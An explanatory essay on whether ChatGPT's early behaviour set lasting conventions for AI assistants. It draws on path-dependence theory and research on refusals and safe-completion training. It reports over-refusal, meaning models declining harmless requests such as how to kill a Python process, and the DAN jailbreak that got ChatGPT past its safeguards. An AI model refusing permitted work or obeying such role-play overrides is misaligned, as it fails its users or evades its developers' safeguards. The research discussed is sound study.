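# Did the First Widely Used AI Assistant Set Lasting Norms of Behavior?

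## The claim and how to test it

ChatGPT is an AI assistant, a program that answers questions and carries out written tasks in conversation. The American company OpenAI released it on 30 November 2022 as a free research preview and asked the public to report its mistakes. It had a million users within five days. Khaleej Times' *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race* cites two people with knowledge of the figures who said it had more than 30 million users after two months, while analysts at the bank UBS estimated 100 million a month. By either estimate, it was the first general AI assistant in mass use, and in that sense the first mover, although others had built assistants before.

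From the start, the program regularly refused certain requests, told people that it was a language model, and hedged its answers with remarks about what it could not know. It also mostly stayed out of political arguments. A regular behavior becomes a convention once users or developers come to expect it, and anyone who has used another company's assistant will have met similar conventions.

Some writers trace the resemblance back to ChatGPT. The strongest version of their claim is that a small team at one company hurriedly decided how an AI assistant should refuse, describe itself, handle politics and warn its users. Hundreds of millions of people then learned from that product what an assistant is. Competitors copied its behavior because their customers expected it, and regulators wrote rules with it in mind. On this view, if the team had chosen differently in November 2022, assistants today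 would behave differently, even with the same technology and the same public.

Several people hold parts of this claim. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues, 2026) argues that ChatGPT's release led the public to see conversation as the standard way to use AI, and that this was one of the sharpest turns in recent history toward a single way of using computers. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT at OpenAI, has described how little planning went into the product. The team shipped it in ten days, according to *Inside ChatGPT* in Lenny's Newsletter. In August 2025, according to Lenny Distilled, Turley said that chat was simply the easiest thing to ship and that the number of imitators baffled him. The blogger nostalgebraist argued more broadly, in the discussion under *the void* (2025), an essay on the character that assistants play, that most or all of the noticeable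 qualities of today's assistants are either things people chose early on, perhaps thoughtlessly, or things the models filled in where people had left the description blank.

The general name for the effect is path dependence, which means that the outcome depends on which choices came first, as well as on present costs and preferences. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026), a paper on people who turn to AI for comfort, adds that each early choice makes the chosen path seem easier to stay on and makes switching to another harder. Lock-in is the extreme case, in which leaving the established option is so hard that no one will do it, even if a better one exists. Economists have formal models of when that happens, with the QWERTY keyboard as their usual example. An assistant's behavior can easily be path dependent without being locked in. A developer can change the wording of a refusal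 with some retraining, so ChatGPT's early wording could have influenced the whole industry and still be easy to abandon.

### What came before ChatGPT

A language model is a program that developers train on a very large body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. After this first stage it is called a base model, and it has no settled manner. *The many masks LLMs wear*, from Understanding AI, gives the example of asking a base model about the capital of France. The model may continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy, because lists of questions are common in its training text. Researchers found that if they laid out the text as a script in which a user asks an assistant a question, the model would write the assistant's reply. The assistant is therefore a character in a script, and somebody has to decide what that character is like.

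In December 2021 Anthropic, another American AI company, published *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), which proposed an assistant that would be helpful, honest and harmless. The researchers got a base model to act as this assistant by prompting it with fourteen invented conversations, about 4,600 words in all, which two of them had written without much effort to optimize them. None of the conversations showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request, but the models often avoided harmful behavior anyway. The paper's written criteria were more explicit. The assistant should politely refuse to help with dangerous acts such as building a bomb, give sensitive or consequential advice with modesty and care, and be honest about its own abilities. These criteria outlined three of the conventions that people associated with ChatGPT a year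 later.

OpenAI's own forerunner was InstructGPT, a version of its base model GPT-3 that followed instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, built it in three steps:

- Forty contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the model learned to imitate them.
- The contractors ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and the researchers trained a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer a contractor would prefer.
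- The first model produced new answers, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm adjusted the first model toward higher scores.

This is training on human feedback, and it worked well enough that the contractors preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times its size. A few early decisions could have wide effects because the model generalizes from what the raters liked, so their preferences also shape its answers to questions that no rater saw. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that these preferences were mostly those of their contractors and of the researchers themselves, not "human values" in any wider sense. Chat was then a minor use, making up 8.4 percent of the prompts that the researchers sorted by type, compared with 45.6 percent for generating text.

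The two companies' work was connected. Ouyang and colleagues took the terms helpful, honest and harmless from the Anthropic paper. Amanda Askell, its first author, is also an author of the InstructGPT paper, for work she did at OpenAI. By April 2022, Anthropic had trained its own assistant on human feedback and described it in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Some of the likeness between ChatGPT and Anthropic's later assistant, Claude, may therefore come from shared earlier work that the public never used.

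Talking programs are much older than ChatGPT. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum built ELIZA, which imitated a therapist by simple pattern matching, and he was unsettled by how readily people felt that it understood them. In the 2010s Apple's Siri and Amazon's Alexa brought voice assistants into phones and living rooms. They handled a far narrower range of requests than ChatGPT, but their makers still had to decide how they should respond to political questions. In internal documents from June 2018, Apple instructed staff to have Siri avoid and deflect questions on subjects such as feminism and the #MeToo movement so that it would appear neutral, according to Engadget's *Apple rewrote Siri to dodge questions about feminism and #MeToo* (2019).

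ChatGPT brought AI chatbots to a wide public. Meta had released a chatbot called BlenderBot some months earlier, but it flopped. Meta took down its next attempt, Galactica, after three days. OpenAI offered a model trained on human feedback through a plain chat window, free and without a waiting list. ChatGPT originated few of the conventions of later assistants, so if it set them, it did so mostly by making one version of them famous.

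### Four conventions at release

OpenAI trained ChatGPT by the InstructGPT method with one main change to the data. Human trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant. ChatGPT showed all four kinds of behavior covered by the claim within its first three months.

A refusal is a reply that declines to do what the user asked. In the release post, OpenAI (2022) said that ChatGPT could reject inappropriate requests. VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly* (2022) tested this on launch day by asking for antisemitic jokes, and welcomed the safeguards it found. The title of Kopytoff's *‘I can’t answer that’* (2023) comes from the reply that OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to give to anyone asking for pornography. The safeguards were unreliable from the beginning. In December 2022 users discovered that if they told the model to play DAN, short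 for "do anything now", a character with no rules, it would supply what it otherwise withheld. The model also declined questions that it could answer correctly, which OpenAI admitted at launch was a result of training it to be more cautious.

The assistant's persona, meaning the character it presents through its name, tone and account of what it is, was thin at first. OpenAI's system prompt, the standing instruction that a developer places ahead of every conversation, called it only "Assistant" and described it as a large language model trained by OpenAI. The product's name replaced "Assistant" in January 2023. In its release post, OpenAI listed ChatGPT's constant restating that it was a language model trained by OpenAI as one of the product's faults. It blamed biases in the training data and over-optimization, which means pushing a model so hard toward high scores that it overdoes whatever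 earned them. Someone chose the self-description, but its frequency, which made it the early ChatGPT's best-known verbal tic, seems to have been an unplanned result of training.

OpenAI told the people who rated answers to avoid taking a position on controversial topics and to favor no political group. It made this public in *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023), after complaints about bias, many of which it accepted as valid. It also released part of the guidelines, the *Snapshot of ChatGPT model behavior guidelines*, with advice on "culture war" subjects. In a sample from ChatGPT's release post, a user asks about Christopher Columbus coming to the US in 2015. ChatGPT corrects the premise, plays along, and then attributes opinions of Columbus to other people, saying that many no longer see him as a hero and that "some people argue" he was a brutal conqueror. InstructGPT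 answered the same prompt by saying that Columbus had been very excited to visit.

Disclaimers are statements in a reply that limit its authority. The familiar ones concern medicine and law, but ChatGPT also used them on other subjects. In another sample from the release post, a user pastes in faulty code. Over two replies, ChatGPT says three times that it is difficult to tell what is wrong without more information, and in between it proposes a fix. The opening screen also warned users by listing the program's limitations beside its capabilities and some examples.

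### How an early convention could last

The most careful version of the argument that such beginnings matter is about future AI. In *The importance of AI character*, MacAskill and Davidson (2026) consider systems far more powerful than the ChatGPT of 2022, which advise heads of state or run whole organizations, and ask whether the character that companies give to AI now will make a lasting difference. They answer yes, partly because of path dependence. They accept that competition and users' wishes limit how a company can build its assistant, but argue that earlier events helped to shape those limits, so more than one arrangement could be stable.

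Their example contrasts an "obedient" assistant with an "ethical" one. The obedient assistant follows instructions and rarely refuses. The ethical assistant acts on a fuller moral understanding and steers toward the long-term interest of society or the user. Suppose a landlord wants a letter that will frighten a tenant into moving out while staying just inside the law. The obedient assistant writes it, while the ethical one objects or proposes a different letter.

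Two countries with the same laws and technology could end up with different norms for AI, depending on which kind of assistant most people happened to use first. In one country, most people's first assistants were of the ethical kind. People there expect an AI to have commitments, so the landlord's letter would cause a scandal, and companies have good commercial reasons to avoid scandals. In the other country, people first met AI as an instrument, an extension of the user's own will. It seems natural there that an assistant should help with anything legal, and a company whose product argued with landlords would lose them as customers. Economists call each of these situations an equilibrium, a state that nobody has a reason to depart from on their own. Companies build the kind of assistant people expect, and using it reinforces that expectation.

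MacAskill and Davidson name several ways the early state could persist, starting with expectations. The public has no firm ideas yet about how AI should behave, so people will get them from the assistants they have already used. A late-2025 survey of 388 users, reported in *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026), gives this some support. Of the 14 respondents who had switched to Claude as their main assistant, 11 came from ChatGPT, as did 18 of the 21 who had switched to Gemini, Google's assistant. The groups are tiny, but both suggest that many of the customers rivals won had learned what an assistant does from ChatGPT. The survey also found that people whose first AI tool was ChatGPT rated it 1.34 points higher, on a five-point scale, than people who came to it from a competitor. Habit may explain the gap, but it may equally be that people who have already left another product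 are harder to please. In any case, satisfaction with a product is different from an expectation about how it should refuse requests.

Public opinion then influences what companies build and how legislators regulate it. MacAskill and Davidson think that people's views are easy to change on matters they have not thought much about, and cite past swings in opinion on nuclear power, the pesticide DDT and facial recognition. Choices about regulation seem to them even more clearly path-dependent, which is reasonable, since a rule usually stays in force until someone repeals it. But the historical examples support their argument less than they appear to. People used DDT for decades before opinion turned against it, which suggests that the public can also drop an expectation it picked up from an early product.

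Conventions can also persist through the companies themselves. Developers reuse data from one generation of models for the next, employees resist changing what they have always done, and each generation of AI helps build its successor, so its dispositions may pass into the new model. Judging ChatGPT's influence requires knowing which channels carry conventions from one company to another. Staff habits and private training data would explain why OpenAI's later models resemble its earlier ones. A convention can reach Google or Anthropic only through users who expect it, executives who imitate it, laws that require it, or ChatGPT text in the rival's training data.

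MacAskill and Davidson add a slower process. They expect people to come to rely on assistants as advisers, therapists and friends. Those relationships will partly shape people's moral views, as will contact with others whose views formed the same way. Earlier assistants would then have partly shaped which kind of assistant people want.

### The case that first choices wash out

MacAskill and Davidson also state the main objection, which they call important, that two forces could determine how assistants behave regardless of what came first. One is competition for profit, user satisfaction, public approval and military power. It might push every company toward the same narrow range of behavior, with assistants that help as much as possible, seldom refuse and perhaps flatter. Or it might push companies to let each user adjust the assistant, which would leave no common standard to inherit. The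 other force is human instruction. When a task has a correct answer that someone can check, an assistant's character has little effect on what it does. A user who is set on something will ignore the assistant's objections, split the task into innocent-looking parts, or retrain the model.

The early history of ChatGPT offers some support for this. DAN appeared within weeks of the release, and in February 2023, less than three months after the release, OpenAI promised an upgrade that would let users customize the assistant's behavior within limits. Users who dislike being lectured by one assistant can also easily switch to another. In the survey by Awan and colleagues, 82.4 percent of the 170 users who gave full answers worked with at least two assistants, and the average was nearly three. The respondents came largely from technology forums on Reddit and from professional networks, so the general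 public probably switches less easily.

MacAskill and Davidson make four replies to the objection, one of which is path dependence. They also say that competition is only a loose constraint, since companies with very different cultures succeed, and Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and xAI's Grok differ in meaningful ways. This is a good answer to the objection, but it raises a problem for the claim about ChatGPT. If four leading assistants are visibly different, then neither competition nor the first mover has made them alike.

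Another reply is that some changes cost a company almost nothing and could do a great deal of good. Markets do not test how an assistant behaves in a constitutional crisis, because such crises are rare, and users will tolerate a mildly annoying habit rather than change products. This suggests that an early choice is most likely to survive where it doesn't drive users away. Nobody cancels a subscription over the phrase an assistant uses to describe itself, whereas refusals do make people complain and leave. The remaining reply, that governments will make demands of powerful AI and that companies should settle these in advance, has little bearing on a chatbot from 2022.

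All of this reasoning is about equilibria that might arise. MacAskill and Davidson find several stable outcomes plausible, but they do not try to measure how ChatGPT affected later assistants. Finding out whether their mechanism operated after November 2022 requires historical evidence about particular conventions.

### Four tests

Four questions can be put to every convention:

1. Did it start with ChatGPT?
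2. Did followers adopt it?
3. Did it last?
4. Would present incentives produce it anyway?

Origin is the easiest to establish, because papers and announcements have dates. Apple's 2018 instructions for Siri already called for political neutrality, and Askell and colleagues had written down the polite refusal in 2021, so neither convention began with ChatGPT. ChatGPT could still have spread them, but somebody had reasons to adopt them before it existed.

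Similar behavior alone does not show that one company adopted another's norm. Companies may behave alike because of a common cause, such as legal liability or user demand. The best evidence of copying is a shared arbitrary detail, such as a subscription price of exactly 20 dollars a month. Any company with large computing bills would sooner or later charge its users, so the fact that they all charge is not evidence of copying. Turley arrived at ChatGPT's 20-dollar price after posting a short survey on the chat service Discord, when the team was also considering a slightly higher price. In the interview passage that Willison quotes, Turley says that many other companies ended up copying it.

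A lasting convention should appear in several successive models, preferably through a period when the company had some reason to drop it. Its survival is weak evidence if the company had no such reason.

The question about incentives is the hardest. In a medical trial, a group that doesn't receive the drug shows what would have happened without it. There is no such control group here, because no one can observe a world in which Google's or Anthropic's assistant reached the public first. Turley has the same difficulty even with the price and, by the same account, often wonders what would have happened if OpenAI had set a different one. Assistants from rival companies decline to explain how to build a bomb, but this doesn't help decide between path dependence and common cause, since both predict it. The companies may have inherited the refusal, or each may have adopted it to avoid a lawsuit.

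A deeper problem, which follows from MacAskill and Davidson's own argument, is that present incentives may themselves be effects of the past. If users today want a neutral assistant because ChatGPT led them to expect one, then their demand is both a current commercial pressure and an effect of the first mover. A study of the current market would show only the pressure.

Three kinds of evidence can partly substitute for a control group. The first is the behavior of assistants from before November 2022 that faced similar pressures, such as Siri. The second is how companies respond when a convention becomes expensive. If they soon drop it, precedent was not what kept them following it. The third is whether users minded when a company deliberately broke with the convention.

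## The QWERTY keyboard and the conditions for lock-in

The QWERTY example comes from Paul David's 1985 paper *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*. David asked why the top row of letters on a computer keyboard still spelled QWERTYUIOP when nothing in the engineering of a computer required it. He found the answer in the typewriter trade of the late nineteenth century.

### How the layout won

Christopher Latham Sholes, a printer in Milwaukee, was by David's count the fifty-second person to invent the typewriter. In his machine, each key swung a metal bar up against the underside of the paper, where the typist could not see the result. Two bars struck in quick succession could clash and stick, and every later stroke then printed the same letter until the typist lifted the carriage to look. Sholes spent about six years rearranging an alphabetical keyboard to reduce these clashes. The arms maker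 Remington took over production in 1873, and its mechanics finished the layout.

For some years QWERTY could easily have disappeared. Remington's typewriter business was close to bankruptcy in 1878, and David estimates that the United States had little more than 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of the 1880s. Some rival designs had no typebars that could clash. Two of them, the Hammond and the Blickensderfer, came with an "Ideal" keyboard whose main row held the letters DHIATENSOR, which are enough to spell over 70 percent of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of these typebar-free machines began to offer QWERTY as an option.

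David's explanation is touch typing, which appeared late in the 1880s and used the Remington layout from the start. Once people typed from memory, a typewriter was only half of a system, and the other half was the typist's training. He names three features of that system that together produced lock-in:

- Technical interrelatedness means that the parts of a system have to fit each other. An office got more use from a typewriter if the typists it could hire already knew the layout.
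- Economies of scale mean here that the whole system becomes cheaper to use as more people adopt it. Each office that bought a QWERTY machine gave typists another reason to learn QWERTY, and each typist who learned it gave offices another reason to buy one.
- Quasi-irreversible investment is money or effort that people cannot easily recover or redirect. A typist who had memorized one layout could not exchange that memory for another.

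The last condition applied to typists much more than to manufacturers. Changing the keys on a machine was getting cheaper, while the cost of retraining typists kept rising. Employers had little reason to pay for retraining, since a typist could take the new skill to another firm. Manufacturers therefore profited by adapting the machines to the typists.

David claimed that early events, some of them accidental, decided which keyboard layout became standard, and that the industry settled on the wrong one. The distinction between these claims matters to the later dispute. He supported the second claim with US Navy experiments from the 1940s on a rival layout that August Dvorak had patented in the 1930s. The Navy reported that retraining typists on the Dvorak keyboard paid for itself within ten days of their return to full-time work.

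### Arthur's model of adoption

The economist W. Brian Arthur developed a mathematical model of lock-in. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) begins with an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may choose either side of the road. Nobody can predict which side will win, but once one side is far enough ahead, everybody joins it. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) brought the full model to a wide audience.

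In the model, two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. People choose between them one at a time, in random order. Each person takes whichever is worth more to them at that moment and keeps it permanently. Half of them prefer A and half prefer B, but each technology can also become more valuable as more people adopt it.

Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose that people who prefer A value it at 10 and B at 8, while people who prefer B value B at 10 and A at 8. Each earlier adoption adds 0.1 to an option's value. If *a* people have already taken A and *b* people have taken B, someone who prefers B will nevertheless choose A when

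8 + 0.1*a* > 10 + 0.1*b*, or *a* − *b* > 20.

People follow their own taste while either option's lead is below 20. If A leads by exactly 20, a person who prefers B is indifferent, and if A leads by more than that, the next person who prefers B takes A as well. That increases the lead, so everyone afterward also takes A. The same thing happens in reverse if B gets more than 20 ahead. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* derives the general rule that the threshold equals the difference in taste divided by the bonus for each adoption. With a bonus of 0.01, the threshold is 2 divided by 0.01, or 200. If the bonus is zero, no lead is large enough to change anyone's choice, so the market tends toward an even split and there is no lock-in.

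If the bonus is positive and constant, one option will eventually win, because the lead moves up and down like a gambler's winnings on a series of coin tosses and sooner or later crosses a threshold. The size of the bonus determines how much early luck matters. If A happens to get ten adoptions ahead near the beginning, it goes on to win about three times in four with a bonus of 0.1, but barely more than half the time with a bonus of 0.01. The smaller bonus also delays the outcome. From an even start, lock-in takes about 400 adoptions on average with the larger bonus and about 40,000 with the smaller one, by which time people's tastes or the products may have changed.

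Arthur concluded that the winner need not be the better option, even though everyone chose rationally. He also concluded that a small subsidy to the loser will not bring it back after lock-in, because each new adoption widens the gap in value. But lock-in depends on the benefits of adoption continuing to grow. If they level off, both technologies can survive.

### Was QWERTY a mistake?

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis reexamined the typing evidence in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) and found virtually nothing to show that QWERTY was worse than Dvorak. They had trouble even finding the Navy study. In *Typing Errors* (Reason, 1996), they recount that several major libraries failed to produce it before they located a copy with an organization called Dvorak International.

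The Navy study deserved much less trust than it had received. Fourteen typists retrained on Dvorak machines and went from 32 to 56 words a minute, a gain of 75 percent, while a comparison group of eighteen had extra training on QWERTY and gained 28 percent. But the report calculated the two gains differently. It compared the Dvorak typists' first test with their last, but used the averages of the first four and last four tests for the QWERTY typists, which counted some of their early improvement as part of their starting speed. Liebowitz and Margolis calculated that averaging the first four tests was enough to cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half. According to Earle Strong, a professor who later tested the keyboards himself, Dvorak, who owned the patent, ran the Navy experiment.

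Strong's own test, for the US government in the 1950s, had the opposite result. Ten government typists needed well over 25 days of training on Dvorak, at four hours a day, to regain their QWERTY speed. They then improved more slowly than ten QWERTY typists of similar skill who were also getting extra practice. This is good evidence, though from very few people, about whether an employer should have retrained its staff. It is weaker evidence about which layout a beginner should learn, because everyone tested already knew QWERTY. Studies of finger movements put the difference between the layouts at a few percentage points.

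The broader objection concerns what path dependence is supposed to prove. Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, distinguish three degrees of it:

- In first-degree path dependence, an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm. Someone who happens to part their hair on the left may do so for life and lose nothing by it.
- In second-degree path dependence, the choice turns out worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known that when they made it. People may regret the result without having made an avoidable mistake.
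- In third-degree path dependence, the error was remediable. A better outcome was feasible, people knew enough to recognize it, and they still failed to reach it.

Liebowitz and Margolis regard the first two as common and unsurprising. Only the third conflicts with the usual economic view of markets, and they think it requires very restrictive conditions. If someone knows that B would serve everyone better, that person can make money by buying the rights to B, subsidizing its first users and recovering the cost from later ones. Arthur's model excludes this possibility by assuming that the technologies are open to all and that nobody can set their prices. Laboratory evidence also supports Liebowitz and Margolis's view. In market experiments published in 2009, Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan found no case of people staying with an inferior product, according to Jane Takes On History's *Battle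 of the Keys* (2021). However, a laboratory session is a poor test of habits formed over years of typing.

In *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, David (1999) replied to his critics that a finding that QWERTY is a decent keyboard does not refute the theory, because a process can be path dependent even if every possible outcome is equally good. To establish path dependence, he wrote, a historian has to show that several stable outcomes were possible and that whatever selected one of them had little to do with the consequences that interest people now. He also called the argument from profit circular, because its conclusion that markets have made no mistakes rests on the assumption that markets correct them.

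David was less convincing when he argued that the critics should have to prove that QWERTY was efficient. Neither side could observe a world that had adopted another keyboard, and someone who says that an industry chose the wrong system ought to have evidence of a better one. Andreas Reinstaller and Werner Hölzl, who took David's side in a 2009 article, had similar trouble. Langlois (2009), in *QWERTY in the Long Run*, thought they had misread the standard they needed to meet, which was to show that the outcome was both regrettable afterward and somehow avoidable beforehand.

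Later work also casts doubt on the idea that QWERTY's success was an accident. Kay (2013), in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, examined which letters had neighboring type bars in an 1896 Remington, since neighboring bars were likely to jam. He then searched *A Tale of Two Cities* for those pairs of letters. With QWERTY, a risky pair came up about once every 860 words, compared with once every 14 words for an alphabetical layout in the same machine and once every 27 for Dvorak. QWERTY was an excellent design for the machine it came with, and Kay concludes that it succeeded on technical merit.

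But QWERTY had that merit only on a particular machine. By the mid-1890s, according to David, improvements in typewriters were removing the mechanical reason for QWERTY just as the industry was adopting it as a standard. Language Log's *QWERTY forever* reports that in 1889 Sholes himself applied for a patent on a different layout, one of several he considered more efficient. The history therefore gives much better support to the claim that a convention can outlive its original purpose than to the claim that the world is stuck with a bad keyboard. The first claim is enough for the case of ChatGPT, since the way today's assistants refuse requests could come from choices made in 2022 even if no better way lost out.

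### Norms that nobody buys

A keyboard layout spreads when people buy machines and learn to use them. Norms of conduct can spread in other ways, which Baronchelli (2024), in *Shaping new norms for AI*, sorts by where the norm comes from. A formal authority, such as a government, can impose a norm and punish those who break it, while an informal authority can only propose one and hope that others follow. Norms can also form without anyone planning them, when people try to match those around them.

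Formal norms can last long after they stop making sense. Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 required a person with a red flag to walk 60 yards ahead of every self-propelled vehicle, and it stayed in force for 31 years. Baronchelli's example of informal authority is more relevant to first movers. Soon after ChatGPT's release, several influential scientific publishers decided it could not be listed as an author. He warns that institutions in the same field watch one another, so they may adopt the standard of whichever acted first or has the most prestige, without really comparing alternatives.

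Bottom-up norms resemble Arthur's markets. In models and experiments, several practices may compete for a long time before one quickly takes over. The winner is not necessarily the best, since moderate differences in quality have little effect on which practice spreads. The norm is then hard to overturn, because each person does better by doing what everyone else does.

According to the theory of critical mass, an established convention can still change if a minority committed to a different practice becomes large enough to convert everyone else. Baronchelli cites experiments that put the tipping point at about 25 percent of the population, and modeling that suggests a lower figure. But people in those experiments had to coordinate with one another. Anthropic does not need Google's assistant to refuse requests in the same way as its own, so one company could abandon a convention without first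 persuading a quarter of the industry. The figure would be more relevant to users if they learn from each other what to expect of an assistant.

Baronchelli mostly discusses how people should use AI, such as whether they should disclose its help, rather than how an assistant should behave. His categories still fit the claim about ChatGPT. OpenAI could not make competitors adopt its conventions, so if they copied them, OpenAI acted as an informal authority. Governments could later turn some of those conventions into formal norms.

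### Do assistants meet the conditions?

Technical interrelatedness is weak between AI assistants, whereas it was strong between railway lines. The encyclopedia article *Path Dependence* explains that new lines nearly always took the gauge of the tracks they connected to, even when their engineers preferred another, because trains had to run from one line to the next. By contrast, a person can put the same question to ChatGPT and Claude in ordinary English, and neither has to work like the other to answer it. Businesses that have built software around one model's behavior may have more to adjust if they switch.

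Economies of scale are easier to find, but most of them benefit the company. A large user base brings OpenAI revenue and makes its product better known, but the product's conventions do not necessarily become more useful as they spread. A disclaimer on medical answers is no more helpful to the next person after a million others have received it. In Arthur's model, the bonus for each adoption is close to zero for that user, so even an enormous lead would not produce lock-in.

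The bonus could be larger for developers. In MacAskill and Davidson's example of the landlord's letter, a company whose assistant writes the letter faces a greater risk of scandal as more of the other assistants refuse. This is a form of increasing returns, but it depends on the public noticing the behavior and caring about it.

The third condition, irreversible investment, is only weakly met on the supply side. A developer can retrain a model within months, and some changes, such as renaming the assistant, need only an edit to the system prompt. Arthur assumed that people choose once and keep what they chose, but someone can use two different assistants on the same day.

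However, lock-in occurred in David's account even though a typewriter's keys were cheap to alter. Liebowitz and Margolis give a price of five dollars in the 1930s, and manufacturers used this flexibility to give typists the layout they already knew. Similarly, a company that can easily change its assistant can easily give users whatever they expect. If those expectations came from ChatGPT, easy retraining would help its conventions spread. Lock-in therefore depends mainly on whether anything outside the developers' control is hard to change.

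Three likely sources of lock-in are users' habits, training data and law. Users' habits are the closest counterpart to the typist's memory, though learning to type a request in plain language takes much less effort than learning a keyboard. David (1994), in *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?*, gives a reason why even easily learned habits might matter. Shared experience gives people compatible expectations, which let them coordinate without anyone directing them. Training data matters because text that ChatGPT wrote remains on the web and in collections of example conversations, and a developer who trains on it may reproduce its phrases without having decided to. Developers can remove such text, but somebody has to notice the problem first. No developer can change the law on its own.

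### A lead is not a convention

ChatGPT's market share is not a reliable measure of its influence, because a company's lead can last longer or shorter than its conventions. The typewriter makers Hammond and Blickensderfer, for example, sold machines successfully with their own keyboards, later supplied QWERTY, and stayed in business after their own keyboards had fallen out of use.

Betamax, by contrast, lost its early lead to VHS, a rival format for home video recorders. Sony introduced Betamax in 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. VHS recorders went on sale there in the summer of 1977 with a longer recording time, and within months they were outselling Sony's. Liebowitz and Margolis cite this as evidence that a better product can overcome an early lead. But they also describe a 1976 meeting where Sony's representatives first saw the VHS machine and concluded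 that it was a copy of Betamax. The two used the same method of packing the signal onto the tape, and Sony had shared the technical details of its own version with its rivals. Much of the technology that Sony had brought to market first continued in the machines that replaced Betamax.

OpenAI might keep most of its users while abandoning the way ChatGPT refused requests in 2022. Or a competitor might take those users with an assistant that still hedges, stays neutral and describes itself much as the early ChatGPT did.

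## Refusals: from declining outright to answering within limits

For more than two years after its release, ChatGPT either answered a risky request in full or declined it. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI trained its models to choose between the two. Training rewarded the model for complying with requests that the company's policy counted as safe and for refusing the others. From many such examples, the model learned which requests to decline. It would decline a request for help with making a bomb, usually with a stock apology such as "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that."

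This method depended on the user's apparent intent. Under OpenAI's earlier policy on crime, the model had to refuse any prompt that sought advice or instructions for wrongdoing, or that looked too much like one that did. Yuan and colleagues think this suited early models such as the original GPT-4, which did not reason at length before replying. But it is often hard to tell from a short message why someone wants information, so a model that has to guess will sometimes help people who hide a bad purpose or turn away people who don't have one.

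### Refusals of harmless requests

Over-refusal means declining a harmless request. To "kill" a Python process is to stop a running program written in the Python programming language. When asked how to kill a Python process, Meta's model Llama 2 replied that it could not advise anyone on harming "any living being, including a Python process". *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) gives this example and suggests that such models react to surface signs of danger rather than to what the person wants.

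Researchers measure over-refusal by giving a model harmless prompts that sound dangerous. The share it declines is its over-refusal rate. XSTest, the first test made for this purpose, has 250 manually written safe prompts, and the later OR-Bench has 80,000. A second measure, the harmful compliance rate, is the share of harmful prompts that get an unsafe answer.

Studies disagree on whether models that refuse more harmless requests are safer with harmful ones. OR-Bench compared 32 models and found that the safer ones refused more harmless requests. Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation (*r* = −0.03) across 21 open-weight models, which anyone can download. On OR-Bench, a small version of Qwen 2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, refused 0.8 percent of the harmless prompts and gave unsafe answers to 0.16 percent of the harmful ones. The Indian model Airavata refused 40.7 percent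 of the harmless prompts and still gave unsafe answers to 11.7 percent of the harmful ones. This suggests that much of the caution in early assistants did not make them safer, and that developers could remove it if they had a reason to.

The simplest way to count refusals is to search for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot" at the start of a reply, but this can overcount or undercount them. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) compares this method with judgments of what each reply actually did. The phrase search gave OpenAI's GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8 percent, but the judged rate was 20.9 percent, because the model often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, the phrase search found a rate of 7.0 percent, while the judged rate was 11.5 percent, because the model declines in a more conversational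 way.

The choice of prompts matters even more. The models in the same study refused at most 2.8 percent of the XSTest prompts, but between 15.2 and 45.2 percent of those in a newer set called FalseReject. A good result on an older test may only mean that the test has become too easy.

### Safe completion

In August 2025 OpenAI introduced a different method, safe completion, with GPT-5. The method trains a model to be as helpful as it safely can, instead of choosing between full compliance and refusal. The model's answer has to be safe whether the request looks innocent or suspicious.

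The method is meant for dual-use requests, where the same information has both legitimate and dangerous uses. OpenAI's public announcement, *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, gives the example of someone who asks how much energy it takes to ignite a firework display. That person could be preparing for the Fourth of July or building explosives.

Yuan and colleagues asked o3, an OpenAI model with the older refusal training, two versions of a more technical fireworks question. Both asked for the same electrical details for igniting a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. The model supplied the calculations when the question read like an engineering exercise, but gave the stock apology when it began with "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance".

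GPT-5 withheld the numbers when given the version that read like an exercise. It explained why, pointed to safety codes and manufacturers' data sheets, and offered to draft a checklist of questions for a supplier. This answer was less helpful for a licensed fireworks technician than o3's. Safe completion can therefore make a model stricter with politely worded requests, so it is not simply a more lenient kind of refusal training.

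The training has two stages. In the first, the model learns to imitate good examples. To produce them, OpenAI gives a reasoning model a request together with the relevant safety policy and tells it to consult the policy before choosing one of three responses:

- It answers directly if the request is harmless.
- It gives general guidance, without working instructions, if the policy restricts the content but does not forbid it.
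- It declines politely if it cannot safely fulfill even part of the request, with a brief reason and some alternatives.

Another model filters out unsafe answers. OpenAI then trains the new model on the original request, the reasoning and the answer, but not the policy, so that the model learns to apply the policy without being given it.

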